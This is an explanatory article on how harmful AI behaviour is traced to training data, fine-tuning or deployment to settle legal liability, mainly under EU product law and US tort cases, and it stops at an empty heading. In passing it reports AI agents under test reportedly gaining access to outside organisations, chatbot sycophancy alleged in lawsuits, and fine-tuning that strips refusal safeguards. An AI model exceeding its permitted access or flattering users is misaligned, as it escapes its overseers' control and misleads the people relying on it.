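# Tracing harmful AI behaviour to data, fine-tuning or deployment as evidence of legal responsibility

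## The stages of an AI system and the question of who is responsible

When an AI system harms someone, the cause may lie in its training data, in later training that adapted it to a purpose, or in how an organisation used it. Tracing the harm means identifying which of these produced the harmful behaviour, with enough certainty for a court, regulator or insurer to act on the answer. The tests come from machine learning, while the law of civil liability addresses who pays. Much of the difficulty arises because few organisations build an AI system from start to finish. Different companies often handle different stages, and each tends to hold only its own records.

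An AI supply chain consists of the organisations that in turn supply data, train a general model, adapt it, build it into a product and put that product into use. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) represents these chains as graphs, with a point for each model or dataset and an arrow from it to anything built from it. One example is an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One organisation trains the language model, the app's developer adapts it, and two unrelated hospitals provide the data for the adaptation.

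### One wrong answer, four organisations

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks the AI assistant on her clinic's website whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore back. The assistant wrongly answers that she can. Taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding, and she ends up in hospital.

Four organisations contributed to that reply. A data supplier collected and sold text, some of it from health forums. A developer trained a large general model on that text and much more. A health-technology company trained the model further on several thousand sample conversations so that it would give health advice in a warm and reassuring tone. The clinic bought access to the further-trained model, wrote instructions for it and connected it to the clinic's patient leaflets.

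The data supplier, the developer and the health company can affect the reply only through the model's weights, the billions of numbers that turn an input text into an output text. Training runs through an enormous quantity of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the model's predictions slightly better. The data supplier never changes the weights directly, but its text helps determine those adjustments. The general model that results, before others adapt it, is called a base model. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the existing weights to suit a purpose or style, usually with far less data. It can add or remove a behaviour. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, give the example of a developer that trains its model to refuse questions about obtaining chemical weapons, and a company further down the chain that overrides this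 training. They add that companies can unintentionally raise a model's risks in this way.

The clinic is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system into use under its own control. It does not change the weights, but it sets the deployment configuration, which is everything around the weights that shapes an answer. The configuration includes the system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions ahead of every question, and retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages that resemble the question and pastes them into the model's input. It also includes tools, filters, memory of earlier conversations, the software version and the sampling settings, which control how much chance enters the choice of words. The text that went into the model may therefore have run to several pages, although the patient saw only one question and one reply.

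So the bad advice could have come from old forum posts, from sample conversations that rewarded reassuring answers, from a leaflet about back pain that doesn't mention warfarin, or from an instruction to keep answers short and not send people to the phone line.

| Stage | Who controls it | What it can change | Records it normally leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supply | Data supplier | The text that shapes the weights | Source lists, licences, data sheets |
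| Base-model training | Base-model developer | All the weights | Code and settings, list of datasets, saved intermediate copies of the weights, test results, model card |
| Fine-tuning | Health company, often on another company's machines | The weights again, for a narrower purpose | Sample conversations, settings, identity of the parent model, test results |
| Deployment | Clinic and its software suppliers | Prompt, documents, tools, filters and settings | Conversation logs, versions of the prompt and documents, software change history |

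*Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) explains that a data sheet lists what a dataset contains, where it came from and how people should use it. A model card does a similar job for a model. Together with the training settings and the name of the parent model, such documents can form a provenance record, which shows what went into a model and who supplied it. The word "normally" in the table is a little too strong. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026), a study of hiring software, recommends that vendors and employers document each party's contribution in a standard form, covering training data, model architecture, fine-tuning and configuration, which suggests that not all of them already do.

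### Why the stages are hard to pull apart

The table gives each stage one owner, but fine-tuning often has two. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes it as joint production, in which the base-model provider supplies the model and the computing infrastructure, while the customer supplies specialised data and expertise. The health company may have chosen every sample conversation and still have no copy of the resulting weights or the training logs.

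The contributions also blend together. Hopkins and colleagues contrast Lego bricks, which keep their shape and colour when joined, with soup. An AI supply chain is closer to soup, because different combinations of data and training can produce the same behaviour. An investigator who has only the finished model therefore can't tell from it which data or training was responsible, which is a practical reason to want the earlier versions as well.

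Each participant has a limited view beyond its own contractual partners. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calls this the "accountability horizon", a term from earlier work by Cobbe and colleagues. The clinic knows the health company but may never have heard of the data supplier. Some risks also belong to no single participant. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points to risks that arise when several companies' technologies interact and that appear only once the system is in use. In the warfarin case, the reassuring model and the incomplete leaflet might each be harmless without the other.

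Two faults that companies traced in 2026 show how easy it is to look for the cause in the wrong place. In the first, users complained in the spring that Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, had got worse. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the causes were three changes to the product around the model. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning before an answer, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had sat idle for over an hour, and a new line in the system prompt capped the length of replies. When engineers tested the effect of individual prompt lines, one evaluation showed a 3% drop. Because the three changes reached different users on different dates, they looked like one vague decline, which the company's own tests did not reproduce at first.

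The other fault was harmless, and the search ran in the opposite direction. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes models that had begun to mention goblins and gremlins often in their answers. A "Nerdy" personality that users could select accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. This suggested that the personality's system prompt was the cause, but it was only part of the explanation. A reward signal, which scores a model's outputs during training, had favoured creature words in 76.2% of the datasets that the company audited, and the habit then spread to answers without the prompt. Both investigations were much easier because a single company held the weights, the training records and the product logs. In the warfarin case, these are spread across several companies, some of which want to avoid being found responsible.

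### What the law asks

English law is a convenient example. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that promotes English law for new technology, published a Legal Statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. It does not bind courts, and few AI liability cases have reached them so far. But Whittaker, a member of the expert group behind the Legal Statement, writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that judges and lawyers have widely cited the Taskforce's earlier statements.

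The law leaves a loss with the person who suffers it unless there is a legal reason to shift it. A contract may provide that reason, and within a supply chain it usually does. But the patient has no contract with the data supplier or the base-model developer, so she has to rely on duties the law imposes on them.

Under fault-based liability, she must show that someone fell short of a required standard of conduct. The main form is negligence. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for practitioners, lists its elements: the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it, and so caused harm of a foreseeable and legally recognised type. A health company may well have been careless if it never tested its model on common drug interactions, but perhaps not if it tested thoroughly and missed a freak failure.

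Under strict liability, the patient doesn't have to prove carelessness, but she must show that a product had a defect and that the defect injured her. The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 defines a product as defective if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect. One wrong answer doesn't automatically make an AI assistant defective under that test. Countries also differ on whether strict liability covers software on its own.

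Both routes require a cause in fact, usually a but-for cause, meaning that the injury would not have happened without what the defendant did or supplied. In the example, the claimant must prove two links: that the assistant would have given a proper warning if the leaflet had been complete, and that the patient would then have left the ibuprofen alone. Experiments on the system bear on the first link, while the second needs ordinary evidence about the patient. A claim can fail on the first link alone. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) points out that a claimant has to establish what would probably have happened with reasonable care, and that it may be hard to reproduce what the AI would have generated.

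The burden of proof is the duty to prove a claim, and it normally falls on the person who brings it. The standard of proof is how convinced the decision-maker must be. In most common-law civil cases it is "more likely than not", which English lawyers call the balance of probabilities; criminal courts require much more. The civil standard can be hard to meet when several companies contributed to a system. Suppose the evidence leaves a 45% chance that fine-tuning alone caused the wrong answer, a 35% chance that the leaflet did and a 20% chance that the base model did. Under the ordinary rule, the patient fails to prove causation against any of the three companies, although one of them certainly caused the wrong answer. Courts make exceptions in some such cases, but better technical evidence would address the problem more directly.

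Admissibility is whether a court will hear a piece of evidence at all, which is separate from how persuasive the court finds it. A judge may admit an expert's calculation and then give it almost no weight.

### Component, control and legal answerability

Assigning liability for harmful AI behaviour involves three questions: which component produced the behaviour, which organisation controlled that component, and whether that organisation is legally answerable for the harm. Each requires a different kind of evidence. Showing that fine-tuning caused the behaviour answers only the first question, so it does not by itself establish that the fine-tuning company is liable.

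Experiment and calculation can address the question about the component. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, put it as a counterfactual: how would the model's behaviour have changed if the updates from one training stage had never occurred? For a stage $S$ and an input $x$, the effect is

$$\tau_S = \gamma(x, \theta) - \gamma(x, \theta_{-S})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the finished model's weights, $\theta_{-S}$ for the weights that training would have produced with the updates from stage $S$ skipped, and $\gamma$ for some measure of behaviour, such as the probability of the reply "ibuprofen is fine". Zhang and colleagues call this effect "accountability", which is a stretch. The formula has no term for who ran the stage, what they could have foreseen or whether they took care. It also compares training stages only, so the clinic's prompt and leaflets fall outside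 it. Theories of how people ordinarily assign blame keep these things apart too: as *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes in a review of them, a person can cause an outcome without being responsible for it, and be responsible without deserving blame.

Contracts, access rights and change histories show who controlled a component, but the parties may disagree about them. Tessa was a chatbot that the US charity NEDA offered to people with eating disorders. Its designers had written every response in advance, but some testers later received advice on dieting and weight management. The head of Cass, the company that ran the software, told NPR that a systems upgrade the year before had added a question-and-answer feature using generative AI, and that NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive replied that nobody had told the charity about the change and that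 the charity would not have approved it (Michigan Public, 2023). Even if both sides accept that the new feature produced the advice, that doesn't settle who had authority over the feature.

An organisation can be legally responsible for harm caused by an AI system even if it neither made nor controlled the faulty component. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, relays the Legal Statement's example of an NHS trust, a public hospital body, that buys a diagnostic tool from an outside developer. The trust cannot escape liability to an injured patient by arguing that the defect was the developer's fault, because diagnosis is part of the care that the trust took on. Tracing the fault still matters to the trust, which may want to recover the money from the developer, and it can also matter to the patient. Clyde & Co expect that where a clinician reasonably relied on a tool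 that turned out to be wrong, the defence will argue that there was no breach of duty, and the patient may then have to pursue whoever developed or supplied the tool.

The mismatch can also favour the company whose work technically caused the harm. According to Whittaker's summary of the statement, a base-model developer is in most circumstances unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses of a general-purpose model. The patient might therefore recover nothing from the company that trained the base model, even after proving conclusively that forum posts in its training data produced the warfarin answer.

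In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's death, a US federal court let a claim proceed against Google as the maker of a component of the Character.AI app. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, describes the allegations behind the claim: that the underlying model originated at Google, that Google took a substantial part in integrating it, and that the integration made the app defective and caused the death. Courts take such allegations as true at that stage, so the court did not determine which component produced the harmful behaviour.

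*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests a register that records in advance who controls each layer of an AI system, so that liability for a failure can go to the participant controlling the layer that failed. Such a register would have avoided part of the argument between Cass and NEDA. However, it would not show which layer failed, and it fits badly where a reassuring model and an incomplete leaflet caused the harm together.

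### The order of work

An investigator has good reason to start with the legal claim, because it determines which comparison matters. A claim that the clinic configured the assistant carelessly calls for different tests from a claim that the health company supplied a defective product. The next step is to preserve records quickly, because companies delete logs and replace models, and nobody can rerun a configuration that no longer exists. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) advises lawyers to consider early whether audit logs, model cards and testing documents exist and how to preserve them.

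Investigators should test the deployment before studying the training, mostly because deployment tests take less effort. In a swap test, the investigator replaces one component, keeps the rest fixed and reruns the same inputs. For example, they might ask the same question about ibuprofen with a corrected leaflet. If the wrong answer persists whatever changes around the model, the investigator should suspect the weights and compare the fine-tuned model with its base model next. Even if the answer changes, the weights may still be a cause, as the goblin case showed.

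Looking for particular training examples is worthwhile only after that. This search, called data attribution, estimates how much given examples changed a model's behaviour. The best-known tools are influence functions, formulas that estimate, without retraining, how the behaviour would change if an example counted slightly more or less in training. These estimates can be badly wrong, so they need checking, ideally by counterfactual retraining, which means training the model again without the suspected data and comparing the results. The investigator presents the finding to a court or regulator last, and by then should be able to state which link in the legal claim it supports.

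## What has to be proved, and against whom

How much tracing a claimant needs depends on the type of legal claim she brings. In negligence, the patient who took ibuprofen with warfarin has to link her bleeding to a particular company's carelessness. In product liability, it may be enough to show that the assistant as a whole was less safe than people are entitled to expect. It is then mostly up to the companies to settle among themselves whether the fault lay in the forum posts, the sample conversations or the leaflet. The main argument for leaving that work to them is that they hold most of the records.

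### Europe's new product rules

The fullest example of the product route is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. It replaces a 1985 directive and governs products that companies place on the EU market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (The date was 9 December until a correction in May 2026.) An assistant already on sale before then stays under the old rules, at least until its makers change it so much that it counts as a new product. Lawyers will presumably disagree about when that happens to models that change every few weeks.

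A directive takes effect through national laws, and many states are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, lists three states that had finished by August: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Germany has since followed. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that the German parliament passed the new act on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October, while Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December. In Sweden a parliamentary committee backed a bill in November, but its proposed start date is 1 January 2027, three weeks after the deadline, according to the parliament's notice, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (Sveriges riksdag, 2026). Reed Smith found no public sign of work in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. A claimant can't normally enforce a directive against a private company,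 so for a while her rights may depend on which country the clinic is in.

Suppose, then, that the clinic is in Munich and that the assistant first went on sale in January 2027.

The directive lists software as a product, which settles a long argument about whether it is one. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for work. The patient's bleeding qualifies, but a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool would usually have to claim under another law.

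Several companies may owe her compensation. The manufacturer is anyone who develops the product, has someone else make it, or presents themselves as its maker by putting their name or trademark on it. The health company qualifies because it developed the health model. The clinic might also qualify if it put its own name and logo on the assistant, even though nobody there has trained a model.

The base-model developer is the maker of a component, which can be intangible. It is liable if the component was defective and made the finished product defective, and if the finished product's manufacturer integrated the component or agreed to its integration. Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt, so a volunteer group that gave away a base model would not be liable for it. The health company would still be liable, because a manufacturer is liable for defective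 components within its control.

The data supplier's liability is much less certain. A component has to be "integrated into, or inter-connected with" the product, and it is debatable whether text used only to adjust the weights during training qualifies. If it doesn't, the patient has no claim against the supplier under these rules, although tracing the answer to a forum post might still help the developer in a contract dispute.

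In the earlier example, there was a 45% chance that the fine-tuning was the source, a 35% chance that it was the leaflet and a 20% chance that it was the base model. The rule about components lets the patient add the chances for the fine-tuning and the base model, because the health company's product contains both. The total is 65%, so on a "more likely than not" standard she could succeed against the company without showing which of the two was the source. If the clinic counts as the manufacturer of the whole assistant, including the prompt and leaflets, she hardly needs the percentages, because all three possible sources are part of its product.

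Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, also counts as a manufacturer. Where product safety rules set no threshold of their own, a modification is substantial if it both changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk. The amount of data or computing power used to make the change is not part of the test.

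"Control" has a wide meaning here. A manufacturer has it when it authorises or consents to someone else's modification, and also when it can supply updates. If the developer runs the fine-tuning on its own machines at the health company's request, the change was probably within the developer's control. The health company is then responsible as the developer of its own health product, and the developer loses a defence it might otherwise have had.

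### Disclosure and presumptions

Once a claimant has sued and shown that her claim is plausible, the court must, at her request, order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must be able to protect trade secrets. Courts can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which is useful for evidence such as large training logs.

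The clinic can't hand over a list of training datasets that it has never seen, so the records a claimant can obtain depend largely on whom they sue. The article also doesn't clearly allow a court to order a new experiment, such as putting the patient's question to the base model. National practice may differ. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) reports that Denmark's draft lets courts order new documents that compile existing information, while Finland's only lets them order a party to present evidence that already exists, and rules out fines for disobedience.

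The claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. But a court presumes that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that it had to disclose.
- The claimant shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of harm she suffered.
- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances.

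A fluent but wrong answer about ibuprofen is harder to classify as an obvious malfunction than a phone that catches fire, because the software produced text as it always does and the patient could see nothing wrong. Her lawyer would probably prefer to use one of the other situations, or to prove the defect directly by showing that the assistant repeatedly gives dangerous answers about common drug interactions. Showing that next month's version gets the question right wouldn't be enough, since under the directive a better later product does not by itself make the earlier one defective.

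Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is "of a kind typically consistent with the defect". Serious bleeding after bad advice about a blood thinner fits that description well. The presumption may also spare the patient from proving that she would not have taken the ibuprofen after a proper warning, although the defendants can try to prove that she would have taken it anyway.

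A more general presumption covers defect, causation or both. It applies where the claimant still faces excessive difficulties of proof after disclosure, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity, and shows that the defect or the causal link is likely. This is a real help to claimants in Germany, where a civil judge must ordinarily be convinced of a fact and a probability just over 50% isn't enough. It could help very little in Ireland, where "more likely than not" is already the ordinary standard, depending on how courts read "likely". Reed Smith note that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording for the required difficulty, which may conflict with the directive's ban on stricter or looser national rules.

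Defendants can rebut every one of these presumptions. More importantly for technical evidence, the presumptions connect a product to an injury but don't identify the stage that made the product defective. They therefore help the patient most against the company that sold the finished assistant. Against the base-model developer, she would still have to show that the base model made the assistant defective, or else treat the base model itself as a defective product.

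### Defences that shift the tracing to companies

Stage-by-stage tracing becomes relevant again in the defences, where the defendant bears the burden of proof. A component maker escapes liability if it proves that the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product or to instructions from that product's manufacturer. The base-model developer could try to prove that its model reliably warned about warfarin until the health company trained it to be reassuring. To do this, the developer would have to compare the base and fine-tuned models, which it is in a much better position to do than the patient.

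A company that became liable by substantially modifying a product has a defence if it proves that the defect relates to a part the modification did not affect. This defence works for a car with new seats and defective original brakes, but it works poorly for a model because fine-tuning can alter weights throughout the network, and no separate part of the network handles a topic such as drug interactions. The modifier would have to show that the base model gave the same wrong answer before fine-tuning. Whether a court would accept unchanged behaviour as an unaffected "part" is an open question.

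Manufacturers can also argue that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. This defence is narrow for software, because it fails where the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, including an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification. A developer that consented to the fine-tuning that caused the defect may therefore be unable to rely on this defence, even if the model was not defective when it was released.

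The development-risk defence protects a company if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. States may opt out of it. Freeman and colleagues list nine that have chosen to keep it, including Germany, while Finland's draft leaves it out. The defence would be hard to use in the warfarin case, because asking a health assistant about a well-known drug interaction requires no advance in science. It might matter more for a behaviour that appears only in rare combinations of prompt, memory and tools.

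If two or more companies are liable for the same damage, they can be liable jointly and severally, so the patient can collect the full sum from any one of them. She receives no less if a third party also contributed to the damage, although her own fault may reduce the sum. The company that pays can then pursue the others under national law in a separate dispute over how to divide the sum. Contracts between the companies can affect that dispute but can't limit the patient's rights. For instance, under the directive, a manufacturer that has agreed to waive recourse against a small software supplier is bound by the waiver, although Germany and Slovakia left this rule out of their drafts.

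These are fairly strong reasons to start with the company whose name is on the assistant. The patient has three years to bring a claim from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the identity of a liable company.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

The EU AI Act imposes safety and documentation duties on AI companies. Regulators mainly enforce it, and it does not itself provide compensation, but breaching one of its mandatory safety requirements can trigger the presumption of defect in a compensation claim. The Act also places many duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, so the duties of a company that fine-tunes someone else's model depend partly on whether it becomes a provider too.

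The Act leaves this open, and the European Commission has tried to address it with guidelines. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), another law firm's analysis, explains that the modifier becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. Under the guidelines, a modification that uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the original model indicates such a change. The new provider's duties then cover the modification, with additional duties if the original model carried systemic risk.

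Most fine-tuning comes nowhere near this. Suppose the base model learned from 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and the health company trained it three times over on 5,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each. For a model of a given size, training compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so

$$\frac{C_{\text{fine-tuning}}}{C_{\text{base}}} \approx \frac{5{,}000 \times 1{,}000 \times 3}{15 \times 10^{12}} = 10^{-6}$$

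The health company used about a millionth of the original compute, which is below the guideline's threshold by a factor of more than 300,000. It could have taught the model to dismiss every drug interaction and still have fallen that far short. The Commission could treat such a company as a provider because compute is not the only criterion, but the threshold gives little guidance on when it would do so, since nearly all cases fall below it.

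Orrick points to further gaps. The guidelines do not explain whether a series of small modifications counts cumulatively towards the one-third threshold. Below that threshold, the original provider seems to remain responsible for documenting the modified model, but it may not know about the modification because the Act doesn't oblige modifiers to report it. A company that markets the modified model under its own name may be an exception. Orrick advises providers to include reporting duties and audit rights in their contracts. An investigator's most useful record of fine-tuning may therefore exist only if a contract required it.

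Hacker and Holweg propose a better test in *The regulation of fine-tuning* (2025). It combines a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", an assessment of whether the modification introduces or amplifies risks. They would also align the AI Act one to one with the Product Liability Directive, so that a company that becomes a new provider under the Act also becomes a new manufacturer under the directive. Finally, they recommend testing base and modified models jointly, which would produce the comparison needed in a later dispute.

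The case for adding consequences to the test is strong, because removing a safeguard takes so little compute. The one-to-one mapping is more doubtful. The directive's definition already depends on purpose and hazard, and it makes a company liable for software it develops, whether or not the company "substantially" modified anything. If courts adopted the Commission's compute figure along with the mapping, some fine-tuners could escape liability that the directive's text seems to impose on them. The mapping makes sense only if regulators add consequences to the test first.

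In *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, Leyi Zhang (2026) objects that liability law still treats fine-tuning as an ordinary use of a model. Zhang calls it "capability reconfiguration" because it changes what a model will do and which risks it carries. Zhang therefore argues that liability should be assigned according to control, with a duty of care throughout the fine-tuning process, separate liability for data, and duties to disclose risks and keep records. In Zhang's view, the EU's doctrine of substantial modification is moving towards this approach, while China's rules on generative AI provide principles but no specific method of attribution.

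This describes fine-tuning much more accurately than "use" does. But control is a less clear basis for liability than it sounds, because two companies often share the work of fine-tuning, and each could plausibly blame the other for a safeguard lost in the process. The proposed record-keeping would be valuable whichever company was held liable.

### The liability directive that Europe dropped

The Product Liability Directive leaves fault-based claims to national law. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make those claims easier. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed a causal link between a defendant's fault, such as a careless choice of training data, and an AI system's output, such as a wrong answer. That link is the hardest one for an outsider to prove. The claimant would still have had to establish the fault and that the output caused the damage.

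The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law. The European Parliament debated the question again on 22 October 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) describes in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist vice-president, called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, wanted a new act that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right answered that the AI Act already gave Europe a full set of rules, parts of which are not yet in force. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, had taken a similar position at a summit in Dublin the week before, according to Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*.

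Jahangir links the renewed interest to incidents in which AI agents under test reportedly gained access to outside organisations. The critics have a point about these cases, because regulators can fine a company under the AI Act, but the fine doesn't compensate the victim. The product rules may not help either, because a manufacturer has a defence if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, which may be true of a model in internal testing. Victims who are organisations can't use the directive at all. The withdrawal matters less for ordinary consumer harms like the patient's, because the product rules already give her presumptions of defect and causation.

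### Claims in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law. The largest group of chatbot cases is the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a coordinated proceeding in California known as JCCP 5431. The petition that led to it alleges that OpenAI's product was defective in design, that the company failed to warn users of its risks, and that it released the product without reasonable safety testing. These allegations require different evidence, even when they concern the same conversation.

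The petition's design defect claim cites features such as persistent memory, human-like expressions of empathy, and sycophancy, a tendency to agree with and flatter the user. Memory is part of the deployment configuration. Sycophancy comes largely from training, though a system prompt can strengthen or weaken it. Because OpenAI controls all of these, the plaintiffs don't have to sort them by company as the warfarin patient would, but they do have to connect the design to the injury. In California courts, plaintiffs can prove a design defect by showing either that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or that its design caused the injury. If they show the second, the maker has to prove that the benefits of the design outweigh its risks.

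A failure-to-warn claim may require almost no tracing inside the model. The plaintiff has to show that the company knew or should have known of a risk, that it gave no adequate warning, and that a warning would have made a difference. Test results and internal messages are better evidence of this than any analysis of weights. For negligence, the plaintiff also has to show that the company behaved unreasonably, for example in how long it tested the model or what it did with the results.

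The allegations are still unproven. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated 3 February, covered twelve cases and recommended San Francisco as the place to hear them. OpenAI supported coordination and two of the plaintiffs opposed it. The judge stayed the cases until a coordination trial judge was appointed, and barred new motions about disclosure or the adequacy of the complaints in the meantime. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, from one of the groups behind the lawsuits, reports that the Judicial Council has ordered coordination of the cases, which allege that the GPT-4o model is a defective product. These decisions are procedural and do not establish what caused the deaths and injuries.

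Other suits come closer to the warfarin example. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports parents' allegation that the chatbot designed a schedule for their daughter to taper off the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, the plaintiff alleges that bad medical advice delayed treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. A claim can fail without any dispute about how the model works, as OpenAI's defence in a different sort of case shows. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company, sued over a mass shooting at Florida State University, argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn.

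The claim against Google in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which survived an early challenge in 2025, is more informative about supply chains. Under the usual American rule, a component's maker is liable if the component itself was defective. It can also be liable if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the finished product, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm. The allegations about Google rely on this second ground.

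This route matters for upstream developers generally. A plaintiff who claims that a base model was itself defective has to separate its behaviour from everything that later companies added. She can instead use contracts, emails and engineers' testimony to prove substantial participation, and then show that the combined product was defective. A developer that only sells access to a general model is safer than one whose staff helped to build the app. The defendants in this case agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury had to decide what Google's technology had contributed.

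### Misbehaviour as evidence of carelessness

Proof of breach is often the weakest part of a negligence claim against a developer, because outsiders rarely know what careful training would have looked like. In product liability cases, courts sometimes let a plaintiff rely on the malfunction itself as evidence of a defect, without identifying the faulty part. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, suggests extending this malfunction doctrine to negligence. The plaintiff could then reach the jury without further evidence of breach if a model behaves in a way closely analogous to an intentional tort or a crime, or clearly violates legitimate expectations of safe performance.

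The obvious objection is that this weakens the requirement to prove fault. Nobody yet knows how to train a model that never misbehaves, so a developer could take every reasonable precaution and still face a jury. Jurors who have read a disturbing chat transcript may not want to excuse the developer. A partial answer is that the plaintiff could still lose at trial, where the developer could present its tests and safeguards, which it knows far more about than the plaintiff does. But trials are expensive, and many companies would settle before anyone examined whether they had been careful.

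The doctrine fits best where one company built and ran the whole system, and it would help less where several companies' combined work caused the harm. In product liability, a plaintiff who relies on a malfunction generally has to show that other causes, such as later alterations, do not fully explain it. A base-model developer would point to the fine-tuning and the system prompt as other causes. So the doctrine could excuse the warfarin patient from explaining what was careless about the training, but she would still have to show whose training it was.

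Ramakrishnan also warns that the prospect of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. A company that tests thoroughly creates documents that a plaintiff can use against it. A malfunction doctrine would not remove the incentive to avoid testing, but it might weaken it a little, since a developer that had not tested would have no results to show the jury.

### Missing records

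Courts have long been able to draw an adverse inference when a party withholds or destroys evidence, which means concluding that the evidence would have hurt that party. If the clinic deleted the log of the patient's conversation after she complained, a court might infer that the log would have confirmed her account of the assistant's reply.

In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the loss of electronic records. It applies when a party should have preserved information for litigation but lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and nobody can restore or replace it. If the loss prejudices the other side, the judge can order measures to cure that prejudice. The judge may presume that the information was unfavourable, or tell the jury that it may or must do so, only if the party intended to deprive the other side of it. Forgetting to switch off automatic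 deletion would normally not be enough for that presumption. State courts, including those hearing the ChatGPT cases, have their own rules.

English courts have more room to judge each case on its facts. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), an employer breached its duty to measure noise levels on its ships, then relied on the lack of measurements when a former worker sued over hearing loss. The Court of Appeal held that a defendant who makes proof difficult in this way risks adverse findings. By analogy, a health company with a duty to test its assistant should not benefit from having no test results, although a court would first have to find that the duty existed.

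The European presumption for undisclosed evidence is stronger in one respect, because its text does not require a finding of bad intent. But it covers only relevant evidence at the defendant's disposal. A company that deleted its training checkpoints (saved intermediate copies of the weights) years before anyone complained may have nothing left to disclose. The claimant would then have to rely on the presumption for cases where proof is excessively difficult, or on national rules. Separate logging duties may help with deployment records.

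An adverse inference also works only against the party that lost the evidence. The clinic's missing logs do not help the patient's case against a base-model developer that kept all its records. They may even help the developer, which can argue that nobody can now rule out a bad system prompt as the cause.

| Legal route | What the claimant must trace | What the court presumes |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The injury to a careless act by a particular defendant | Nothing at the outset; it may draw inferences from missing records |
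| Product Liability Directive, against the maker of the finished product | The injury to a defect in the product as a whole | A defect, causation or both, if the conditions are met; the maker can rebut |
| Product Liability Directive, against a component maker | The product's defect to that component | The same links between product and injury, but not which component was at fault; the component maker must prove its defences |
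| Product Liability Directive, against a substantial modifier | The injury to the modified product, and the modification to that company | The same links; the modifier must prove that the defect lies in an unaffected part |
| AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Fault by the defendant, and the damage to the AI's output | The link between the fault and the output, under certain conditions |
| US design defect | The injury to the product's design | Nothing about causation; in California the maker may then have to justify the design |
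| US failure to warn | The injury to the absence of an adequate warning | Usually nothing |
| US component maker | The harm to a defective component, or to an integration in which its maker took a substantial part | Usually nothing |
| Negligence with a malfunction doctrine (proposed) | The misbehaviour to the defendant's model, and the injury to the misbehaviour | Nothing, but the jury may infer breach from the misbehaviour |

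## Securing deployment records and testing the deployment

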